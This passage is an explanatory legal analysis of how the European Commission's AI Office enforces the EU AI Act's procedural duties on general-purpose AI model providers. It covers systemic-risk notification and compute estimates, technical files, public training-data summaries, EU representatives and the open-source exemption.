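# Enforcement when providers of general-purpose AI models miss procedural duties under the EU AI Act

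## The rules, the regulator and what counts as a procedural breach

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants, while Chapter V concerns the general-purpose models inside those products. Chapter V requires the companies that provide these models to notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), keep technical documents, publish information and report incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to investigate companies that fail to meet one of these duties, order them to comply and fine them.

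### Models and providers

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many systems. Large language models are the typical example. The legal definition, in Article 3(63), sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission offers a rule of thumb in its FAQ for companies. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. However, a model above that threshold may not qualify if it can do only one narrow task, and a smaller model may qualify if it is versatile enough.

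Some of these models carry heavier duties because they present "systemic risk". *Article 55*, a page in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online guide to the Act, reproduces the legal definition, which ties the term to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over the AI as examples. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate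 other models. Safeguards do not take a model out of this category, because in the Commission's view they make the risk acceptable but do not remove it.

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or for free. Article 2(1)(a) applies regardless of where the provider is based, as shown in the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou that offers its model in the EU has the same basic duties as one in Paris. It must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless an open-source exemption applies.

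Chapter V applies only to providers, so an employer that buys model licences for its staff has no duties under it. A company that uses its own model only internally can still be a provider. Such use can count as placing the model on the market if the model is essential to a service the company sells in the EU or if its use affects the rights of people there. A company also becomes a provider if it significantly modifies someone else's model. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which few modifications currently do.

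It is unclear whether Chapter V applies to a company that sells its model only outside the EU when a customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. The Future of Life Institute thinks it could, because recital 97 extends the rules to models that form part of a system, but concedes that this reading has not yet been confirmed in practice. The question matters because a company that successfully denies being a provider avoids every duty in the table below.

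### The duties in Chapter V

The table follows the official consolidated text of the Act, including the European Commission's *Article 52* and the European Commission's *Article 53*.

| Duty | Article | Who owes it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission that a model meets the condition for systemic risk | 52(1) | Providers of models that meet the high-impact capability condition | Without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will |
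| Keep technical documentation and supply it to the authorities | 53(1)(a) | All providers, except those of open-source models without systemic risk | Always current; supplied on request |
| Give information to downstream providers, the companies that build systems on the model | 53(1)(b) | Same as above | Always current; no fixed date |
| Put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53(1)(c) | All providers | No date in the article |
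| Publish a summary of the training content | 53(1)(d) | All providers | No date in the article |
| Cooperate with the Commission and national authorities | 53(3) | All providers | As necessary |
| Appoint an authorised representative in the EU | 54 | Providers outside the EU, except those of open-source models without systemic risk | Before placing the model on the EU market |
| Evaluate the model, including documented adversarial testing | 55(1)(a) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Continuing |
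| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 55(1)(b) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Continuing |
| Track, document and report serious incidents | 55(1)(c) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and attack | 55(1)(d) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Continuing |

Only the notification has a deadline in days or weeks. Most of the other duties apply continuously, so in practice compliance depends on whether the provider has an adequate, current document when somebody asks for it.

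The open-source exemptions exist because a provider that publishes its model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence has already disclosed much of what the technical file would contain. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because an open release does not by itself reveal the training data or how the provider respected copyright.

Providers have two further duties outside Chapter V, in the provisions on the Commission's enforcement powers. A provider must answer a formal request for information under Article 91 and give the Commission access to a model for evaluation under Article 92.

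### Three dates

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and talked with them about compliance. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

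That last date can also apply to newer releases, because the Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever name the provider sells it under. A model released in autumn 2026 may therefore legally count as one from early 2025, which would give its provider almost another year to comply. The Commission acknowledges this in its FAQ and adds that deciding whether a release counts as an older model may require technical details that are not public. So an outsider who finds no training summary for a recent release cannot conclude that the provider has broken the law. The law firm WSGR advises providers to work out which of their models the rules already cover and to record the basis for that analysis, which is sensible because the AI Office will presumably want to see the reasoning.

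### Why the Commission enforces these duties

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls the enforcement of rules on AI systems "hybrid" because the Commission and the member states share the work. For general-purpose AI models, Article 88, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. Article 3 defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency, and any reference to it in the Act is legally a reference to the Commission.

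The Commission's general argument for an EU law was that differing national responses could fragment the single market. This argument is stronger for models than for most products because a single model can be built into thousands of products across all 27 member states. Without Article 88, each country's authority could demand the same file from the same provider and reach its own conclusion. But centralisation makes enforcement depend on the AI Office's staff and priorities. If the office does not pursue a missing document, no national regulator can open its own Chapter V case.

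National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products obey EU rules, may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model provider where their own work makes this necessary and proportionate. An authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for that information.

In July 2026, days before the enforcement powers began, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone the duties of model providers, the start of enforcement against them or the 2027 date for older models, so press coverage of a "delay" to the AI Act can mislead.

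The Omnibus changed only one provision in Chapter V, Article 56(6), on codes of practice. These are voluntary documents that providers can follow to show compliance. The Commission assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, but it can no longer approve a code through a formal implementing act. The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's exclusive authority over AI *systems* to cover those where the same corporate group develops both the system and the model. Recital 33 describes powers for that work, including on-site inspections and periodic penalties, but it ties them to systems, so they do not necessarily apply to models.

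### Procedural and substantive duties

A procedural duty is a duty to notify, document, publish, report, appoint a representative or answer the regulator. A substantive duty concerns the model itself, such as a duty to reduce its risks or secure it against theft. The Future of Life Institute defines "procedural" more narrowly, as covering only dealings with the regulator, such as notifications and answers to requests. It counts technical documentation and the training summary as substantive because they concern the model. That definition is defensible, but the wider one suits the study of enforcement better, because the AI Office has to establish much the same facts about a notification as about a technical file: whether it exists, when it appeared, and whether it is complete and true.

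Calling a breach procedural probably does not affect whether the Commission can impose a fine. Article 101 allows fines for infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act, and separately for failing to answer a request, give access or carry out a measure. The institute considers it highly plausible that "the relevant provisions" cover failing to notify or to appoint a representative. No decision has tested this yet.

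The line between procedural and substantive breaches is sometimes unclear, especially under Article 55. If a provider cannot produce a risk assessment for an advanced model, its engineers may still have run the tests, discussed the results and fixed what they found without writing it up. Some weeks of writing may then supply the missing document. But if nobody assessed the risks at all, the safety work itself is missing, and writing a document now would only hide that. The AI Office cannot tell the two cases apart at first, because in both it asks for an assessment and receives none.

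If the information from a provider is insufficient, the Commission may evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The evaluation can help show whether the provider failed to do the safety work or only failed to document it. A provider that did the work therefore has a strong reason to produce its records before an evaluation begins.

Other duties also require both a document and conduct that matches it. Article 53 requires a provider to put a copyright policy in place and use it to identify and respect rights holders' reservations, so a well-written policy that the company's web crawlers do not follow does not satisfy the duty. Notification is different, because the safety duties apply from the moment a model meets the condition for systemic risk, whether or not the provider has notified anyone. Failing to notify only makes it harder for the AI Office to check compliance with those duties.

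### Four kinds of breach

The document or notice that a procedural duty requires may be absent, late, incomplete or false. The Act does not classify breaches this way, though Article 91 comes close when it forbids "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers to a formal request. The distinction matters because the AI Office prefers to begin with dialogue, and how much dialogue helps depends a good deal on the type of breach. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal exchanges with providers, called technical compliance dialogues, as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers available where dialogue is not enough.

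When a document is **absent**, the usual remedy is to get it produced. If a notification is missing, Article 52 allows the Commission to designate the model on its own initiative. It is harder to notice that a document is missing. Anyone can look for a published training summary, but technical documentation stays with the provider until an authority requests it, and it is not on the Commission's list of documents that providers should submit through its secure platform, EU SEND. A provider could therefore lack a technical file for a long time before anyone found out.

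Once a late report has arrived, ordering the provider to submit it is pointless, so the Commission can only penalise the delay or let it pass. The sensible choice depends on how much harm the delay caused. A notification that arrives ten days late for a model still in training may have done no harm, but a late incident report may have left other companies exposed to the same failure. Lateness is also easier to prove when a duty sets a fixed deadline, such as two weeks, than when it requires action "without undue delay", a standard the provider can dispute.

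A provider and the AI Office may honestly disagree about whether a document is incomplete. Annexes XI and XII of the Act list minimum contents for the documentation, but the training summary need only be "sufficiently detailed", which reasonable people will interpret differently. Dialogue therefore suits this kind of breach best. Some gaps are not breaches. Providers must document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but some lack the hardware data even for an estimate. Under the code of practice, these providers commit to recording which information they lack. That record is more useful to the AI Office than a blank field, whose meaning it would have to guess.

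**False** information is the most serious of the four, because the AI Office may act on it. A fabricated risk assessment can lead the Office to end an inquiry, whereas a missing one would at least prompt it to ask a question. The dialogue between the Office and the provider also works only if the provider's answers are true. Inaccurate answers to a formal request under Article 91 are a separate ground for a fine, whatever the state of the underlying model. A published training summary is not an answer to such a request, so the Commission would more naturally rely on a breach of Article 53 if the summary contained a false statement. False and incomplete submissions can also overlap. A provider that hands over nine successful safety tests but leaves out a tenth that failed has misled the regulator, even though every sentence in the file is true.

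## Notifying the Commission that a model poses systemic risk

The legal test for systemic risk, in Article 51, is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to measure, especially before training has finished, so the 10^25 threshold serves as a proxy. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission and sets out what happens if the provider disagrees or does not notify.

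Read literally, Article 52(1) requires a notice for every model with high-impact capabilities, regardless of its training compute. The Commission applies it more narrowly. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider currently has to notify only if its model's training compute has passed or will pass 10^25 operations, or if it has modified someone else's systemic-risk model heavily enough to count as the provider of the modified model. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

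### Estimating the compute

A provider must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning as well as the main pre-training run. Compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts, including compute for discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible. If the provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments that only added to its staff's knowledge, and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. It can also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

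The European Commission lets providers choose their method and describes two. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed that they reach. The other method starts from the model's design. For large "dense" language models, in which every parameter helps to process every token (a word or part of a word), the approximation is:

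C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so using their total parameter count would overestimate the compute.

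Take a dense model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 1.44 × 10^25

The provider's estimate of 1.44 × 10^25 floating-point operations is 44% above the threshold. The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. Even if the true figure were 30% lower, it would be 1.008 × 10^25, still above the threshold, so this provider cannot use the uncertainty as a reason for not notifying the Commission.

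### When a provider "knows"

The two-week period can start, and even end, before training begins. Companies reserve computing capacity for large training runs well in advance, so a provider can work out beforehand whether its model will pass the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run, and to notify the Commission if they can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to exceed the threshold.

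Suppose the provider in the example plans to use 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. With the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission uses in its own sample calculations, the run takes about 34 days. The dates could look like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The company approves the training plan, with an estimate of 1.44 × 10^25 |
| 18 January | Last day to notify the Commission |
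| 1 February | Pre-training starts |
| 24 February | The run passes 10^25 operations |
| 6 March | Pre-training ends |
| 10 March | The provider notifies, 51 days late |

The provider in the table mistakenly counted two weeks from the day the run passed the threshold, instead of from the day it knew the run would pass it. The AI Office therefore learns about the model only after pre-training is over, too late for the informal cooperation during training that the Commission encourages. Even notifying on 18 January may not comply, because the duty is to notify "without delay", with two weeks as the outer limit. A company that has a finished estimate on 4 January may struggle to explain why it needed all fourteen days.

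The date on which the provider gained this knowledge is less clear. A provider could postpone its formal estimate until 31 January, the day before the run, and claim that the deadline was 14 February. I doubt that would work, because the Commission asks what the provider could reasonably foresee, and a company that has reserved 10,000 chips for a month can foresee much about the run. In a dispute, the contracts for computing capacity and the internal approvals would probably matter more than the date of the formal estimate.

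A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life. If pre-training uses 9 × 10^24 operations and later fine-tuning adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting on the day it knows that the fine-tuning will take the model over the threshold.

The Act generally exempts research and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. However, the European Commission explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, that the duty to notify covers the development of models intended for the EU market. A company might respond that it trained a model purely for research and only later decided to sell it, in which case the notification period would arguably start with that decision. This argument is less credible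 from a company that sells every large model it trains than from a university.

The European Commission expected providers to notify it by 16 August 2025 of systemic-risk models that they were already training or planning on 2 August, when the duty took effect, and meant to release afterwards.

### Contents of the notice and arguments for an exception

In the notice, the provider only has to state the compute to two significant figures (1.4 × 10^25 in the example) and describe how it arrived at the number, including any approximations. It sends the notice through EU SEND. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a systemic-risk model supplies the same information about its own compute.

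Under Article 52(2), the provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. Usually it will argue that the presumption is wrong and that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe anything else that affects capabilities, such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use.

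To succeed, the provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. The Commission looks at how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 operations and compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notification. Because the most advanced models keep improving, a model with 1.44 × 10^25 operations has a better case in 2027 than it would have had in 2023. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision, hear the provider and give it access to the file. The Commission says it may also consider information that becomes available after the notification, such as test results from the finished model.

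A provider that contests its model's classification as posing systemic risk must still meet the heavier duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties continue. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, with no retroactive effect. Companies therefore have little reason to contest merely to gain time, but the rule is hard on a small provider with a good case, which has to pay for the safety work until the decision arrives. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that it gave the Commission seriously incomplete or misleading information.

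### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Article 52(4) allows it to do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2025, a year before it gained the power to impose fines.

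A provider can ask for reassessment no earlier than six months after such a designation. If the Commission then maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months from that decision before asking again. Each request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The most natural ground seems to be that newer models have overtaken the designated one.

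Designation has a second use under Article 52(1), where a provider should have notified and did not. The legal effects differ from those of an ordinary designation:

| Situation | Systemic-risk duties begin | How the provider can contest |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies | When the model meets the condition | Arguments submitted with the notice |
| The provider fails to notify and the Commission designates | When the model met the condition, even if that was months earlier | No reassessment procedure in Article 52(5) |
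| The Commission designates under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | Reassessment after six months |

### What a missing notice costs the provider

Failing to notify does not delay a provider's other duties. Suppose the company in the example never notifies, and the Commission designates the model on 1 September 2027. The duties to assess risks, report serious incidents and protect the model will have applied since 24 February, when the training run passed 10^25 floating-point operations. If the company did none of that work, it will have breached those duties for six months as well as failing to notify, which is a much worse position than if it had done the work properly and only forgotten to notify.

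Failing to notify the European Commission can be a breach by itself, and the Commission says that in this situation "the provider may be fined under Article 101".

A provider that does not notify may also lose the chance to argue for an exception, because Article 52(2) allows such arguments "with its notification". Article 52(5) offers reassessment only to providers whose models the Commission designated under paragraph 4, so on its wording it does not help a provider whose model was designated under paragraph 1. The Commission would presumably still have to hear the provider before deciding, as EU law generally requires for adverse decisions. A provider that notifies late but before designation can probably still include its arguments, which is a good reason to send a late notice at once. Once a late notice has arrived, the Commission does not need to designate the model, because the classification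 follows from the Act.

### Checking the provider's figures

The weakest part of this procedure is that the provider supplies the number that decides whether it applies. The provider also holds the relevant records, such as chip logs and the volume of discarded synthetic data. The AI Office can compare a notice with the model's technical documentation, but the provider writes both. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes the broader complaint that the Office enforces rules whose key terms partly depend on providers' own criteria and know-how.

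The 30% tolerance makes it harder still to tell whether a model near the threshold has crossed it, because any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 is compatible with a true figure on either side. A company whose chips ran at 50% utilisation and used 1.1 × 10^25 operations could assume 45%, arrive at 9.9 × 10^24 and send no notice. The AI Office would need the assumptions behind the estimate to show that this was more than an honest error. The Commission expects providers to document these assumptions, which is probably the most useful safeguard available, since a company then has to explain a convenient assumption in writing. The largest developers can gain little from understating utilisation, because their leading models exceed the threshold by too much for a change of a few percentage points to bring the estimate below it.

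Companies may not volunteer this information. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, MLex, 2026). The Office had no enforcement powers at the time. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects providers to have checked their models against the systemic-risk criteria. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, so the Office evidently has some idea of which providers belong in that category.

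### Capable models below the threshold

A provider can count its training compute accurately and still have no duty to notify the Commission about a dangerous model. Distillation is the clearest case, because the Commission's counting rules exclude the parent model's training. A company could use 10^26 operations to train a parent model, distil it into a smaller one with 10^24, and not have to notify the Commission about the smaller model, however much of the parent's ability it retained. The parent would need its own notice if the company meant to place it on the EU market. Better algorithms have a similar effect, since they produce the same capabilities with less compute. The count also excludes the compute used to answer questions, though letting a model reason for longer can improve its results considerably.

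The European Commission does not expect a notice for any model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model therefore enters the systemic-risk category only if the Commission designates it, and someone has to notice the model first. The heavier duties start only when the Commission informs the provider, so a very capable model could be on the market for months before they apply, with no breach by its provider. This gap seems more serious than an occasional late notice.

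The threshold also covers too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, by April 2026, tens of models were about to pass 10^25. Many of them will be well behind the leading models. The office that supervises the most advanced developers must also make an individual decision for each provider that contests its classification.

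*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. A higher threshold would reduce unnecessary notices, but it would also mean relying on designation for more of the capable models trained with less compute. Adding capability benchmarks would address the problem more directly. However, nobody can benchmark a model that does not exist yet, so compute would still be needed for early warning. I would prefer to keep a compute trigger for notices before training and add a capability trigger for finished models.

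### The public list and changes in 2026

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A search in early December 2026 found no such list, though one may exist. A public list would help enforcement because outsiders could notice that a leading model was missing and ask why.

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, an August 2026 review by the research group AIAL, treats two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, as posing systemic risk. The researchers had to infer this from the models' size, technical advances and leading position. The inference is sensible, but it cannot show whether OpenAI had notified the Commission.

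The Digital Omnibus left both articles unchanged, so the threshold is still 10^25. The Commission could change it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act itself. Under *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt" such acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission (2025) has laid the technical groundwork by publishing six expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds. But the August 2026 version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions only that the Commission can amend the threshold and announces no change. There is no sign of revised guidelines either, so a company planning a training run in December 2026 still has to use the current threshold and the counting rules of July 2025.

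## Technical documentation, training-data summaries and representatives in the EU

Whether or not a model passes the compute threshold, Article 53 requires its provider to produce four documents: a technical file for the authorities, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these requirements. Article 54 requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative. Only the summary has to be public, so nearly all the evidence about compliance with these duties concerns it.

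Three of the documents describe the model itself. They overlap, but the wider the audience, the less the provider has to disclose:

| Subject | Technical file (Annex XI) | Downstream information (Annex XII) | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | No | No |
| Training compute and energy use | Yes | No | No |
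| Training data | Type, origin, selection, number of data points, checks for bias | Type, origin and curation | Main sources and broad size ranges |
| Evaluation results | Yes | Not listed | No |
| Maximum input size and software versions | Not listed | Yes | No |
| Who can see it | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Companies that intend to build on the model | Anyone |

### The technical file

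*Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, starting with basic facts such as the model's intended tasks and licence. The provider must also explain what it optimised the model for and how it obtained and selected the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must describe in detail how it evaluated the model, the results, and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Article 53 requires other providers to include evaluation results too, but Annex XI does not specify how much detail they must give.

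The annex requires all this only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A university with a small model can therefore write less than OpenAI, but exactly how much less is unclear. Trade secrets are a weak justification for leaving information out, because Article 53(7), in the European Commission's published text, requires the authorities to keep them confidential.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a provider has the required technical documentation. If the AI Office requests documentation that does not exist, the provider might write it in a hurry and present it as if it had always existed. That would still be a breach, because the provider must keep the documentation up to date all along, but the Office would need version histories or staff testimony to prove it. A provider can also miss the duty less obviously, by not updating the documentation after the last round of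 training.

Gaps are easier to find once the AI Office has the file, because it can check the file against the annex item by item. False entries are harder to spot because the Office has little to compare them with except the provider's own records, as with the compute estimate in a notice.

### Information for downstream providers

A company that builds a product on someone else's model needs to know what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII of the Act therefore requires practical details that the documentation for authorities does not, such as how the model interacts with outside software. The duty also covers companies that only intend to build on the model, so it can apply before a customer signs a contract. The provider may withhold trade secrets from customers, though not from the AI Office. It must still tell customers enough to understand the model's limitations and meet their own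 obligations under the Act.

Customers are well placed to notice when this information is missing or thin. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a channel for them to report this. But a small company that depends on one provider's model may not want to complain about that provider. It may also fail to recognise false information. If the provider says its model is reliable in Polish but the provider's tests show otherwise, the customer will probably find out from its own users.

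Late documentation matters most when the model changes. If a provider replaces the model behind an existing service but leaves the old documentation online, a customer's product may suddenly behave differently, and the customer will look for the fault in its own code.

### The copyright policy

EU copyright law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible content for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rights holder has reserved its rights. The provider's copyright policy must cover how it identifies and respects these reservations. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the duty applies to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. A company therefore cannot avoid it by training in a country with looser copyright rules.

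The Act does not require providers to publish the policy or set a date for it, so a missing or late policy can remain hidden, as a missing technical file can. However, the public summary must describe the measures the provider took to respect reservations, including the opt-out protocols it honours. Website owners can compare this description with their own records. If a provider claims to respect robots.txt, a file listing pages that crawlers should avoid, and a website owner finds in the site's logs that the provider's crawler fetched those pages, the owner has good evidence that the description is false.

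To do this, the owner needs to know the crawler's name. The template requires companies to give the name, but AIAL found in August 2026 that some, including Mistral, had left it out.

### The public summary

Providers cannot choose their own format for the summary. Using the Commission's template is mandatory, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and this also applies to open-source models. The form and its instructions are in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For each type of data, the provider ticks one of three size ranges. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. It also describes how it removed illegal content. Most of the form concerns the sources of the data:

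| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of and links to large datasets, and a general description of the others |
| Data under commercial licence from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for what type of data |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Data it scraped from the web | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site and the most-scraped domains |
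| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text must therefore name every public dataset of more than 300 billion tokens. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by volume of content. If it scraped 2 million domains, the list has 200,000 entries. A small company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so here it would list 1,000.

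The domain list has a large gap because Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset. A provider that trains on it has to name the archive but not the websites inside. AIAL found that most providers named Common Crawl without specifying the version, although its contents differ between versions. A newspaper cannot tell from such a summary whether the training data could have included its articles.

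The provider must publish the training-data summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model when the model goes on the EU market. If it later trains the model on new data that changes the summary, it should publish an update every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For a model that went on the EU market before August 2025, the provider may leave gaps it cannot reasonably fill, but it has to explain them.

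Anyone can see when a training-data summary is missing, and often when one is late. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* pointed out that Google had launched Gemini 3 the month before without a meaningful summary. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, in Tech Policy Press, reported that Google still had not published any. By July, Google had published one for Gemini 3 Pro. Unless the model legally counts as an older one, its summary was more than three months late.

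Readers can also see many of the gaps. AIAL quotes wording too vague for a rights holder to act on, such as Anthropic's statement that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date and Microsoft's that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content.

False statements are much harder to catch, because the AI Office checks whether the provider has filled in the form correctly but does not check individual works. Evidence may have to come from lawsuits or employees. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and AIAL found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. If Anthropic had published a list that omitted Reddit and a court had then found that it scraped Reddit heavily, the AI Office would have had strong evidence that the summary was false. Without a list, the summary is only incomplete, which gives providers a reason to stay vague.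 The AI Office could remove that reason by treating a missing domain list as a serious breach.

### The representative

The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative by written mandate before it places the model on the market. The AI Office can ask the representative for a copy of the mandate. According to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 54*, the representative makes sure the model meets the EU's rules, keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and cooperates with the authorities.

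So the representative should know if the technical file is missing, which hardly anyone else outside the company can. The commentary *Article 54* explains that a representative must end its mandate if it discovers or suspects that the provider no longer complies, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. This gives the Office a source with access to the documents, but the company that the representative would have to report also pays its fees. A provider based in the EU needs no representative, so its file does not get this check.

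Outsiders can partly check whether a provider has appointed an EU representative, because the template for the training-data summary has a field for the name. If an American company leaves the field empty, it has either appointed nobody or filled in the form carelessly. Outsiders cannot see whether the provider made the appointment after launching the model, or whether the mandate omits a required task, such as keeping the technical documentation. Naming a firm that never accepted the role would be false information, though the firm would presumably object.

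### The open-source exemption

A provider is exempt from the duties to keep a technical file, give information to downstream providers and appoint an EU representative only if it publishes its model's weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), architecture and usage information under a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model. A provider whose licence forbids modification does not qualify, even if people can download the model.

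According to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, the exemptions apply particularly to requirements that would be "redundant or impractical" for open models. This is convincing for much of the downstream information, since a developer who has the weights can test the model directly, but less convincing for the technical documentation. The AI Office cannot learn from the weights how the provider selected its data or how much energy it used, so the exemption deprives it of that information.

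The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Open weights do not show which dangerous capabilities the provider tested for or what it found. The provider also cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so the authorities need the test results at least as much as they do for a closed model.

An open model can lose its exemption after release if the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. Its provider must then write technical documentation for a training run that may have ended a year earlier, and Article 53 sets no grace period for doing so. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative, which it would normally have had to do before release. Developers of large open models would therefore be wise to keep good records even while their models are exempt.

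### What researchers have found

No sound study measures compliance with Articles 53 and 54 as a whole. Researchers cannot inspect confidential technical files, and nobody appears to have systematically surveyed the information given to downstream providers or the representatives in the EU. The available studies cover the public training-data summaries, and their counts of these summaries are more reliable than their assessments of whether the summaries are lawful.

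The most careful assessment is *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), two of whom work at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin. The paper divides the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider's name is present and whether a description is clear. One person scored each check as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a second person reviewed the result. The researchers gave important questions more weight and combined the scores into a grade for transparency and another for usefulness.

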